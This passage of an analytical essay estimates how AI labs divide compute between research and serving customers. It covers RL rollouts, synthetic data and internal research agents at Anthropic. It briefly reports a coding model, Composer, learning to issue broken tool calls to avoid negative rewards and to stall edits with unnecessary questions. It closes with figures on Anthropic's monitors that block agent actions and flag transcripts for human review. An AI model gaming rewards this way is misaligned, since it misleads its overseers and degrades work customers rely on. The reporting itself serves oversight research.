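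Price is a poor measure of how consequential a decision is, though. It depends on the model's size and on competition between sellers, and buyers have less reason to pay to prevent other people's losses than their own. The edit to the training code has no price, and estimating one from its few tokens would make the edit look trivial.

It is easier to record whether a model acts autonomously than how much its actions matter, because logs show when it uses other software instead of only replying. In its first index, Vercel put agentic work at 59% of all tokens, double the share six months before. But the log entry for an agent checking the weather can look much like the entry for one deleting a database, and judging how much the deletion matters requires knowing what the database was for.

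## How frontier labs divide compute between research and customers

Some of what labs spend on computing is now public. Developers use part of their compute for R&D, which covers experiments, training, data generation, evaluation and their own agents, and most of the rest to serve customers. At the four developers with usable figures, R&D took between just over half and about 95% of compute spending. These percentages don't measure the share of AI use outside customer feedback, because much R&D compute never runs a finished model for anyone.

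### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI companies and their hardware, made the best-known estimate. It relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. These gave three figures for the year: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years' accounts, so OpenAI may have spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure:

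R&D compute = $3 billion + (2 × $1 billion) = $5 billion.

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute, with about $5 billion (74%) going to R&D and $1.8 billion to inference. Epoch AI counted training and research together as R&D because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished them.

The two-year guess makes little difference to the R&D share, which is 69% without the doubling and 77% with a three-year schedule. The investor documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024, but Epoch AI thinks the totals are about right. OpenAI's revenue that year was around $3.7 billion, so spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a plausible margin of about 50%.

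A bigger problem is that the estimate leaves out inference on chips Microsoft paid for. Microsoft had a licence to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant and its Azure cloud service. Epoch AI thinks this inference may have cost less than OpenAI's own. If it cost the same, R&D would be 58% of all the compute spent on developing and running OpenAI's models.

Audited totals are available for OpenAI in 2025, but not a split between research and customers. The journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, as did about 81% of the cost of revenue (what a company spends to deliver what it sells).

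These figures give only a rough lower limit on OpenAI's R&D compute spending, and the real figure could be far higher. If OpenAI's cost of revenue was no higher than its revenue, at most $10.6 billion of that cost went to Microsoft. The remaining payments to Microsoft, at least about $6 billion, were probably for research compute.

### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI used a similar method for Anthropic, starting from The Information's report on the company's projections in December 2025. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also put Anthropic's spending on training models at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI treated as R&D compute.

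For inference, Epoch AI had to work backwards from a reported gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the fraction of revenue left after the cost of revenue, so

inference compute = (1 − 0.40) × $4.5 billion = $2.7 billion.

Total compute then comes to $6.8 billion, with R&D at 60%. This assumes that Anthropic's cost of revenue is all inference. Companies normally also include costs such as payment fees and customer support, so the $2.7 billion estimate for inference may be somewhat too high. Or it may be too low, if Anthropic left out the cost of serving free users when calculating its margin.

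### What the Anthropic prospectus adds

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, provides better totals. The company filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter figures.

Anthropic's filing lists an expense called compute and infrastructure, which rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic divides its revenue by this expense and calls the result compute efficiency (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026).

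Subtracting the published totals from one another gives most of the quarters:

| Period | Revenue ($ billions) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billions) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| July to September 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| October to December 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | 0.67 or 0.69 |
| January to March 2026 | 4.73 | about 3.4 | about 1.4 |
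| April to June 2026 | 11.56 | about 5.6 | 2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

Tully gives both 67 cents and 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025, so Anthropic's compute spending for the whole year was between $7.3 billion and $7.4 billion. That is $500 million to $600 million more than Epoch AI's total. R&D took 55% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 if none of the difference was R&D, and 64% if all of it was.

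The compute efficiency ratio does not separate spending on research from spending on customers. Sacra points out that it includes spending beyond serving customer requests and does not establish a gross margin. Anthropic could improve the ratio by cutting research, raising prices, or serving customers more cheaply.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to R&D. An estimated "less than a third," or less than about $3 billion, served Claude's customers.

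The estimate probably comes from the gross margin. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, puts a margin of 85% in the headline. If that is the gross margin for the half-year, and if compute is the only cost of serving customers, then

serving compute = (1 − 0.85) × $16.286 billion = $2.44 billion,

or 27% of the compute bill. Any margin above about 82% would give less than a third. The numbers fit, but this is a reconstruction, and Downing's estimate could rest on something else in the filing.

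The other 73% may also not have all been research, since "most" could mean as little as 51%. If R&D took 51% and serving customers took 27%, the remaining 22% of the bill would have gone to something else, and serving free users is one likely explanation.

The third-quarter figures include total compute costs but no comparable split between research and customers. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of that compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity.

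Spending therefore rose by more than 75% in one quarter, but the amount of computing must have risen by less. If short-term chips cost twice as much as long-term ones, Anthropic's $9.9 billion bought only what $7.4 billion would have bought at long-term prices. At an 85% margin, serving customers would account for 26% of the third-quarter bill, though the expensive short-term chips may well have lowered the margin.

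### Did research take a growing share at Anthropic?

On these figures, serving customers took between 36% and 45% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and less than a third in the first half of 2026. The lower 2025 figure uses Epoch AI's $2.7 billion, and the higher one counts all spending except the $4.1 billion for training as serving customers. Research seems to have taken a growing share, but the two years are hard to compare because the 2025 split depends on a reported margin of 40% and the 2026 split probably depends on one of 85%.

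If both margins are right and cover the same things, the cost of serving customers fell from 60 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue within months. At least some of this fall must be real, because at 60 cents, serving customers in the first half of 2026 would have cost $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. The cost could have been at most 55 cents with no research, and at most about 42 cents if research had continued at its 2025 pace.

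A large fall is also plausible because revenue quickly outgrew spending on compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra lists more efficient models, cached inputs and better utilisation as ways to reduce the cost of serving customers.

But these totals don't show that the cost fell all the way to 15 cents. Anthropic's 2025 margin might have counted the compute for free users, for example, while the 2026 margin left it out. The customers' share would then seem to fall even if the company had not changed how it used its chips. A small difference in what was counted would be enough, since the smallest gap between the two years is about three percentage points, or around $300 million over six months.

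The evidence for a rise in research spending is much stronger. Anthropic spent most of $8.945 billion, or at least $4.47 billion, on R&D compute in six months, compared with $4.1 billion to $4.7 billion in all of 2025. That is about twice the previous year's rate or more, regardless of how research's share of compute changed. Higher chip prices may account for some of the increase.

### MiniMax, Z.ai and the labs inside larger companies

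Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI's figures, taken from these accounts, show that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference compute in the first nine months of 2025. They also show that Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference compute in the first half of 2025.

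| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% (55 to 64% with the prospectus total) |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | at least $4.47 billion | under $2.98 billion | over half |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
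| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai's 95% R&D share mostly reflects how little it spent on serving customers. Its revenue for the half-year was only $27 million, and a developer with hardly any customers will have a high R&D share even if it does little research. A developer whose customers run its models on their own machines would also have a high share, because its accounts don't include their computing.

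The Chinese figures also have problems. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), another Epoch AI analysis, gives MiniMax's R&D compute spending as $141 million for the four quarters up to September 2025. That is slightly less than the $142 million for only three of those quarters, so at least one figure must be wrong or the two must count different things. Denain and Wu also note that Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside computing services but not hardware that Z.ai owns. Including that hardware would raise the figure, though probably not by much, since the company seems to rent most of the compute it uses for research.

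Much less is known about Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Each is part of a company with many other businesses. Google trains and serves its models on its own chips in its own data centres, as Sacra notes, so it has no outside supplier's bill to divide. It also uses AI throughout its search and advertising business and rents chips to other firms, including Anthropic. The token figures Google has published for its staff's developer tools don't help much, since they exclude training runs. Meta's chips also rank posts and adverts, so its total spending on AI hardware is a bad guide to what its language models use.

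Estimates based on chip ownership could be badly wrong. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips involved, so an estimate that assigned all of SpaceX's chips to SpaceXAI would count some of Anthropic's research and customer use as SpaceXAI's.

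### Where the accounts can mislead

Free users count as customers in this split, but a developer may record the compute that serves them as either a cost of revenue or marketing, since free access helps win subscribers. Recording it as marketing raises the reported gross margin, and an estimate of inference compute based on that margin will leave out free users. For example, if Anthropic recorded $500 million of compute for free users as marketing in the first half of 2026, including it would raise the customers' share from 27% to 33%.

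Sales through other companies' clouds can make estimates of the share of compute that serves customers too low or too high. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own account, some customer use is missing from OpenAI's compute bill. When a cloud company sells Claude and keeps a commission, Anthropic may record the commission as a cost of revenue even though it doesn't pay for computing, which would make serving customers appear to use more compute than it does. Payments between these companies are also hard to trace. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers at the same time.

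Staff use is even harder to classify. Suppose an Anthropic engineer uses Claude Code on a training experiment while a colleague in sales uses Claude to draft a contract. The company could count both as research, assign each to the employee's department, or leave both in customer traffic because they run on the same servers. The first method would count a sales contract as research, and the last would count all staff use as customer use, although the broad definition places it outside customer feedback. A lab with heavy staff use could change its apparent split considerably just by switching methods.

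One lab's research can also appear as customer use at another lab. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, the training of one model on another's output. This would look like customer traffic on Anthropic's servers, although its purpose was to develop a rival model. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers breaking its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the estimate doesn't include a separate figure for distillation.

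Spending is also an imperfect guide to capacity. A company that rents chips records the cost as it uses them, while a company that buys them usually spreads the purchase price over several years. Anthropic rented nearly everything in the first half of 2026, when its capital spending was only $482 million, so its compute bill should cover most of what it used. That will become less true under Anthropic Direct, its plan to equip its own data centres. Large contracts for future capacity shouldn't be counted, because they don't measure what the company's chips have done so far. Sacra puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, of which only $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026.

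Sharing chips creates a similar problem. A lab might rent enough chips to serve its customers on a busy afternoon, then run experiments on the same chips overnight. The research looks free if the lab counts the whole rent as a cost of serving customers, but R&D's share rises if the lab divides the rent by hours of use. According to Forlini, Anthropic has software that assigns work to different chips across its cloud suppliers, so it could feasibly share chips this way.

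### What R&D compute pays for

Denain and Wu estimate that most R&D compute spending at three AI companies went to work other than final training runs, which produce the released versions of models. These runs took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

For most models, they started from an estimate of the arithmetic involved and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

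A run of 10^24 FLOP on chips rated at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, at 25% utilisation, would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, after dividing by 3,600 to convert seconds into hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with varying utilisation and prices to get a range. They also matched each company's spending to models released about a quarter later, since developers pay for training some months before launch.

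The OpenAI estimate depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI knew more about the chips used to train it than about the number of calculations they performed, so it estimated its cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give roughly $390 million, out of about $500 million for all of OpenAI's final training runs in the period.

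All three percentages are imprecise. MiniMax's figure includes a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without the Hailuo models its share drops to about 12%. The article also gives two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make that part of training considerably more expensive. Still, if OpenAI's final runs had cost twice as much as estimated, they would have taken only about a fifth of its R&D compute.

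The remaining money goes to experiments at various scales, tests of ideas before a final run, basic research, models that the company never releases, and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model writes or filters). Some of it buys very little computation, because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and researchers debug them. Denain and Wu therefore warn that final runs may account for a larger share of computation than of spending. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, the final runs would account for 9.6% of spending but about 17% of the FLOP.

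Much of this work involves no AI use in the ordinary sense. In pre-training, about two thirds of the arithmetic is used to work out how to adjust the weights. The rest produces the model's predictions and resembles inference, but nobody reads the predictions or acts on them. A small experiment that fails after two days may consist entirely of training, and its model may never answer a question.

Other R&D compute runs models that write answers during reinforcement learning, produce synthetic data, answer test questions, and act as agents for the lab's staff. Only this part of R&D compute is relevant to Boaz Barak's argument about obedient AI, so OpenAI's 74% is compatible with his view that most inference could go to AI that customers judge.

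If g is the fraction of R&D compute that runs models to produce output, and all of this output lies outside customer feedback, then for a single lab

outside share = (g × R&D compute) ÷ (g × R&D compute + customer inference).

OpenAI's 2024 figures are $5 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for serving customers. Let g be the fraction of research compute that counts as outside use. With these figures, the outside share is 22% if g is 10%, 50% if g is 36%, and 58% if g is 50%. The narrow definition gives a lower g because it doesn't count text for training and testing as outside use.

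## Reinforcement-learning rollouts and synthetic data as inference

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data strongly affect how much of a lab's R&D compute goes to running models to produce output. In reinforcement learning, each attempt a model makes at a task is called a rollout. Producing rollouts or synthetic data takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer, but customers normally don't see the results.

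### One step of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe each stage of the process in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The numbers below come from *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study that involved training models to act as agents.

1. A program draws a batch of tasks, such as maths problems or bugs to fix. The study used 256 per step. Drawing them takes almost no compute.
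2. The current model writes several rollouts for each task. At eight per task, that makes 2,048 rollouts. This is inference.
3. A checker or a grader scores each rollout. A checker is an ordinary program that, for instance, runs tests on a piece of code. A grader is another model, so its work is also inference.
4. A training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. This is training.
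5. The system copies the new weights to the machines that write rollouts, and the next step begins.

Each of the study's main runs repeated this 1,000 times, producing about 2 million rollouts and 5.2 billion tokens.

The update compares rollouts of the same task. In GRPO, a common method, each rollout gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight attempts at a maths problem succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although the lab has paid to generate it.

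### How much of the work is generation

If a model uses N weights for each token, generating a token takes about 2N operations. Training on it takes about 6N, because the training program has to run the model over the token and then work out how to adjust every weight. If the lab trains on everything the model writes, then

generation's share of the arithmetic = 2N ÷ (2N + 6N) = 25%.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same 8N total, and adds 2N when a reference model, which labs sometimes use to keep training stable, also processes each rollout. Generation then drops to 20% of the arithmetic, but generation and the reference model together account for 40%.

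Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch weights from memory for each one, so much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. If utilisation is 10% for generation and 40% for training, the relative times are 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 and 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15, so generation takes 20 ÷ 35, or 57%, of chip time.

Discarded rollouts raise both percentages, because the lab pays to generate them but not to train on them. If k is the fraction of generated tokens that the lab trains on,

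generation's share of the arithmetic = 2 ÷ (2 + 6k).

This follows from the accounting in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which counts sampled and trained tokens separately. When the lab discards half the sampled tokens, generation takes 40% of the arithmetic and, at the same utilisations, 73% of chip time.

Real training runs can discard much more. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which tests a way of stopping hopeless agent attempts early, reports that generation took 89% of the arithmetic in its baseline, which by the formula implies a k of only about 4%. Dropping groups in which every rollout got the same reward explains some of this. The generation count also includes text the model read, so an agent rereading its own record could explain some of the rest.

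Graders usually add little computation. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats their time as negligible, because a typical reward model reads each answer once and writes nothing. A grader that writes out its reasoning needs more. If it is as large as the model in training, reads every rollout and writes an assessment of equal length, it adds 4N operations per rollout token. Inference then accounts for half of the arithmetic, even if no rollouts are discarded.

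Long agent tasks also raise generation's share, because the model has to read each tool's output and may reprocess earlier text as the record grows. In a talk on training Cursor's coding model, summarised by AI Engineer, Robinson describes single attempts that use hundreds of tool calls and hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens.

### What developers and researchers have measured

Most published measurements give the share of a training step's time spent generating rollouts. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, trained a 14-billion-weight model on 32 chips and found that rollouts took 66 to 72% of the time, scoring 5 to 13% and training 21 to 23%. Scoring took longer when it ran code tests than when it used a 7-billion-weight model as a judge. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that rollouts took an average of 64% of step time for a 7-billion-weight model.

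The share of time spent on generation seems to depend most on the length of the answers. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with long reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a maths model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% once the limit reached 32,000. The share can also fall during a run. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), where an agent trained on 259,200 rollouts, generation took most of the time early on but less as the agent learned to finish tasks in fewer tokens.

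| Source | Workload | Generation's share of step time |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7-billion-weight model | 58 to 71% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14-billion-weight model | 66 to 72% |
| *History Rhymes* | Up to 16,000 tokens | 84 to 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

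These percentages overstate how much output the chips produce, because they include time that many chips spend waiting for the last rollouts to finish. In one step that *EfficientRollout* measured, 99% of rollouts finished within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

Some developers avoid part of this waiting by using separate chips for rollouts and training. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes runs with 16 chips for rollouts and 8 for training. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), reinforcement learning for the larger reasoning model, which has 32 billion weights, used 20 eight-chip machines for inference and another 8 for training, and the training machines spent 75%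 of their time waiting for rollouts.

The Olmo 3 report gives a ratio of about five times as much compute for inference as for training. But 20 inference machines against 8 training machines that work a quarter of the time gives a ratio of ten. The same calculation reproduces the report's figure of 14 for the smaller model, so the five may be a mistake. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which measured the project's energy use, reports 68,500 chip-hours for generation and 27,400 for training in the larger model's final run. Generation took 71% of the chip-hours but a larger share of the energy, 88%, because the training chips draw much less power while idle.

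### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

Until recently, generation was a small part of labs' computing, even if it dominated reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models once used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. This changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to train models to reason at length.

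In an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that the ratio for DeepSeek's R1-Zero was about a fifth. The article said reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and suggested that it could soon account for most training compute. But in September 2025, Epoch AI argued that such growth probably couldn't last much more than a year. Once reinforcement learning is a large part of the compute budget, it can't grow faster than the budget for long.

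Measurements for Olmo 3 show that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million of the project's 8.3 million chip-hours, or 17%, including experiments and failed runs but not synthetic data. Counting only the final runs, its share was 8%. Generating rollouts took 11% of all the chip-hours, but probably a smaller share of the arithmetic, because chip utilisation is low during generation.

The share can be much higher when a company starts from another developer's model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of the compute behind its coding model went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. That figure includes other training, so reinforcement learning alone must have taken less than 85%.

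### Synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

To make synthetic data, a developer has a model write examples, then uses programs or other models to check and filter them. All the writing is inference, and so is any checking a model does. The developer later trains on the examples that pass these checks.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, but notes that phi-4 is an extreme case. The Olmo 3 project used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Some of that time was spent only on testing whether tasks were too easy to be worth using. One of the training stages that used this data, on examples of reasoning, covered only about 22 billion tokens for the final model.

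Those 4.9 million hours are not comparable with the 8.3 million hours of training and experiments because Frontier's processors are weaker, so energy is a fairer measure. Morrison and colleagues' assumptions imply that generating data used about 2.0 gigawatt-hours and rollouts used 1.1, out of 12.3 for the whole project. So about 26% of the energy went into running models to produce text. This excludes evaluation, which their breakdown doesn't list separately.

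If OpenAI had used 26% of its 2024 R&D compute this way, the broad definition would put about 42% of its AI use outside customer feedback. This estimate is weak because OpenAI's mix of work in 2024 may have been very different from a non-profit's a year later. But it suggests that rollouts and synthetic data can matter a lot under the broad definition, even when most R&D compute goes to other work.

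Newer models may rely on synthetic material even more. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says the developer put almost all its post-training effort into automatically producing tasks, solutions and practice environments, and attributes essentially all of the gains to this. Cursor similarly uses earlier versions of Composer to set up and check the training environments for newer ones.

In distillation, the teacher model can generate text for the student model, or it can process existing text and provide its probabilities for each next token. The second method uses inference compute but produces no new text, so a count of output tokens would not include it.

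*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes combining distillation with rollouts. The student wrote its own attempts and was trained to match probabilities supplied by more than ten specialist teachers. If one teacher of the student's size reads each token, that token takes 2N operations to write, 2N for the teacher to read and 6N for training. Inference, which includes the writing and the reading, is then 40% of the arithmetic. With a teacher ten times as large, it is 79%.

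Automated evaluation is all inference, except for any checks that ordinary programs run. To estimate DeepSeek-V4's skill at competitive programming, the developer had it write 32 solutions to each of 114 problems, or 3,648 programs. In some agent tests, the model could take up to 500 steps per task. Labs can repeat tests like these on many versions of a model before releasing one.

| Activity | Inference | Training |
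|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Writing rollouts, scoring by a grader model | Updating the weights |
| Synthetic data | Writing examples, checking by a model | Later training on the examples kept |
| Distillation | Teacher's reading or writing, any attempts by the student | Updating the student |
| Automated evaluation | Writing answers, scoring by a grader model | None |

### Rollout tokens set beside customer traffic

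Olmo 3's developers published enough about its larger reasoning model to estimate the number of rollouts in its final reinforcement-learning run. That run trained on about 18.7 billion tokens. Morrison and colleagues give an average rollout length of over 10,000 tokens, and the Olmo 3 report gives 14,628. Dividing the total by these lengths gives roughly 1.3 to 1.9 million rollouts.

The model probably wrote more tokens than it trained on, and the chip-hours can be used to estimate how many. A model with 32 billion weights needs 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token. If it wrote only 18.7 billion tokens in 68,500 chip-hours, utilisation would be about 0.5%. Denain and Wu give two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, and the lower one, 1 to 10%, implies 39 to 385 billion tokens. The run therefore produced somewhere between 19 and 385 billion tokens.

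Google's model APIs processed about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026. At that rate, they would take 1 to 20 minutes to process as many tokens as the whole run generated. For all of the project's reinforcement learning, they would take between 13 minutes and four and a half hours, assuming the same number of tokens per chip-hour. The total could be higher because the project's smaller models generate tokens faster.

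Counting requests gives a different result. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, it takes only 5 to 7 minutes to match Olmo's 1.3 to 1.9 million rollouts, but an Olmo rollout is about as long as a novella chapter, while an autocomplete request produces a short suggestion.

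A count for one open model is weak evidence about the largest labs. Cursor is training its next model with SpaceXAI on a cluster with the capacity of a million H100s. If a tenth of such a cluster generated rollouts at 10% utilisation, using a model with 100 billion active weights, it would produce about 4.3 trillion tokens a day, or 16% of Google's API traffic in May. The whole cluster would produce 43 trillion, well above that traffic. Google's figure may also include many input tokens, which take less computation to process than the output tokens that make up most of a rollout. Rollouts at a frontier lab could therefore range from a small fraction of customer traffic to a comparable volume.

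### Whether rollouts count as use

Morrison and colleagues call rollout generation "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment", which is basically right in terms of computing. The same software often does both jobs, and a lab could quickly move chips from one to the other. DeepSeek's scheduler, for example, can interrupt any task on its cluster to make room for something more urgent. If the worry is how much computing power runs AI that customers don't judge, it seems odd to leave out a large block of it because of what the chips are doing today.

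Rollouts also shape how the model behaves later. If a checker accepts code that only looks finished, the model can learn to write such code, and millions of customers may then receive it. Customers can complain once the model is released, but by then it has already learned the behavior, and they can't complain about a model the lab never releases.

However, a rollout normally affects nothing outside its test environment. A bad rollout can even be useful, because the model learns from its low score what to avoid. Counting it as a failure in real use would be like counting a carmaker's crash test as a traffic accident. Gholipour and colleagues stress that rollouts are "not ordinary serving", since they exist to supply the next update. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act similarly counts the computing that generates synthetic data as part of training.

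Counting rollouts also makes the outside share depend on technical choices that have little to do with risk. The agent in *Explore More, Drift Less* trained with 32 rollouts per task. Using eight would have cut the count by three quarters without reducing how much anyone relied on the AI.

The case for excluding rollouts, synthetic data and automated evaluation is stronger if the outside share is meant to measure AI whose mistakes can do harm directly, but including them makes more sense if it is meant to measure who controls computing power. The broad definition therefore counts them as outside use, and the narrow definition does not. Under the narrow definition, they should also be left out of the total, because otherwise a lab could halve its apparent outside share just by generating more rollouts.

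Some rollouts are customer use under either definition. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. Cursor found the person directing the model much harder to simulate than the computer, so it also trains on real sessions, producing a new version every five hours. The customers in these sessions chose the product, see the work and can leave, and their reactions become the reward. Counting such a session as both customer traffic and a rollout would overstate total use.

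Even with this close connection to customers, Composer learned to issue broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, according to a summary by daily.dev. Cursor caught both problems. A model can learn similar tricks in a simulated environment, where only the lab's own staff and tests can detect them.

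## AI agents doing research inside the labs

Labs also run agents that write training code, start experiments and report results. Staff rely on this output, whereas a rollout normally ends with a score and nobody relies on what the model wrote. The next model depends partly on whether the agents did their work properly. This work lies outside customer feedback under the broad definition, and under the narrow one too if the agents run on an unreleased model.

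Outsiders know little about how much of this work there is. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The most detailed release since then is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. It covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well Anthropic oversees its agents, and how it allocates its compute.

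Dario Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development a few days earlier. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) says the measurements help add detail to his plan. Anthropic therefore had a reason to show that automation was moving fast. It was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to show that its agents were under control.

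### How Anthropic rated its own research

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 were the most specific categories.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks and how much the AI did.
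4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, rated the level of automation.

The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the one for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. If a training run became unstable, for example, an engineer collaborating with Claude might test possible causes with it one by one, while an engineer letting Claude lead might ask it to find and fix the problem, then read its report.

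In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

Claude was therefore both the study's main subject and its rater. Using a separate Claude model as the judge helps a little, but the two models may well share the same blind spots, and IT之家 mentions no human check of the ratings. The records could also exaggerate AI's role, because an agent usually logs everything it does, while two researchers who agree over lunch to abandon a line of experiments may leave nothing to sample.

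The jump from under 1% to 26% may look more sudden than the underlying change because the scale has discrete levels. If Claude did 70% of a typical task in February and 85% in August, and the leadership level began at 80%, the task would move up a level even though Claude's share had grown by only about a fifth. IT之家 also doesn't explain how Anthropic weighted tasks, so fixing a typo might count as much as choosing the data for a training run.

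Outside checks are possible, but the public can't see much of the evidence behind them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What the agents do and who checks it

Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions that its agents made in August. One monitoring system checks actions before an agent carries them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

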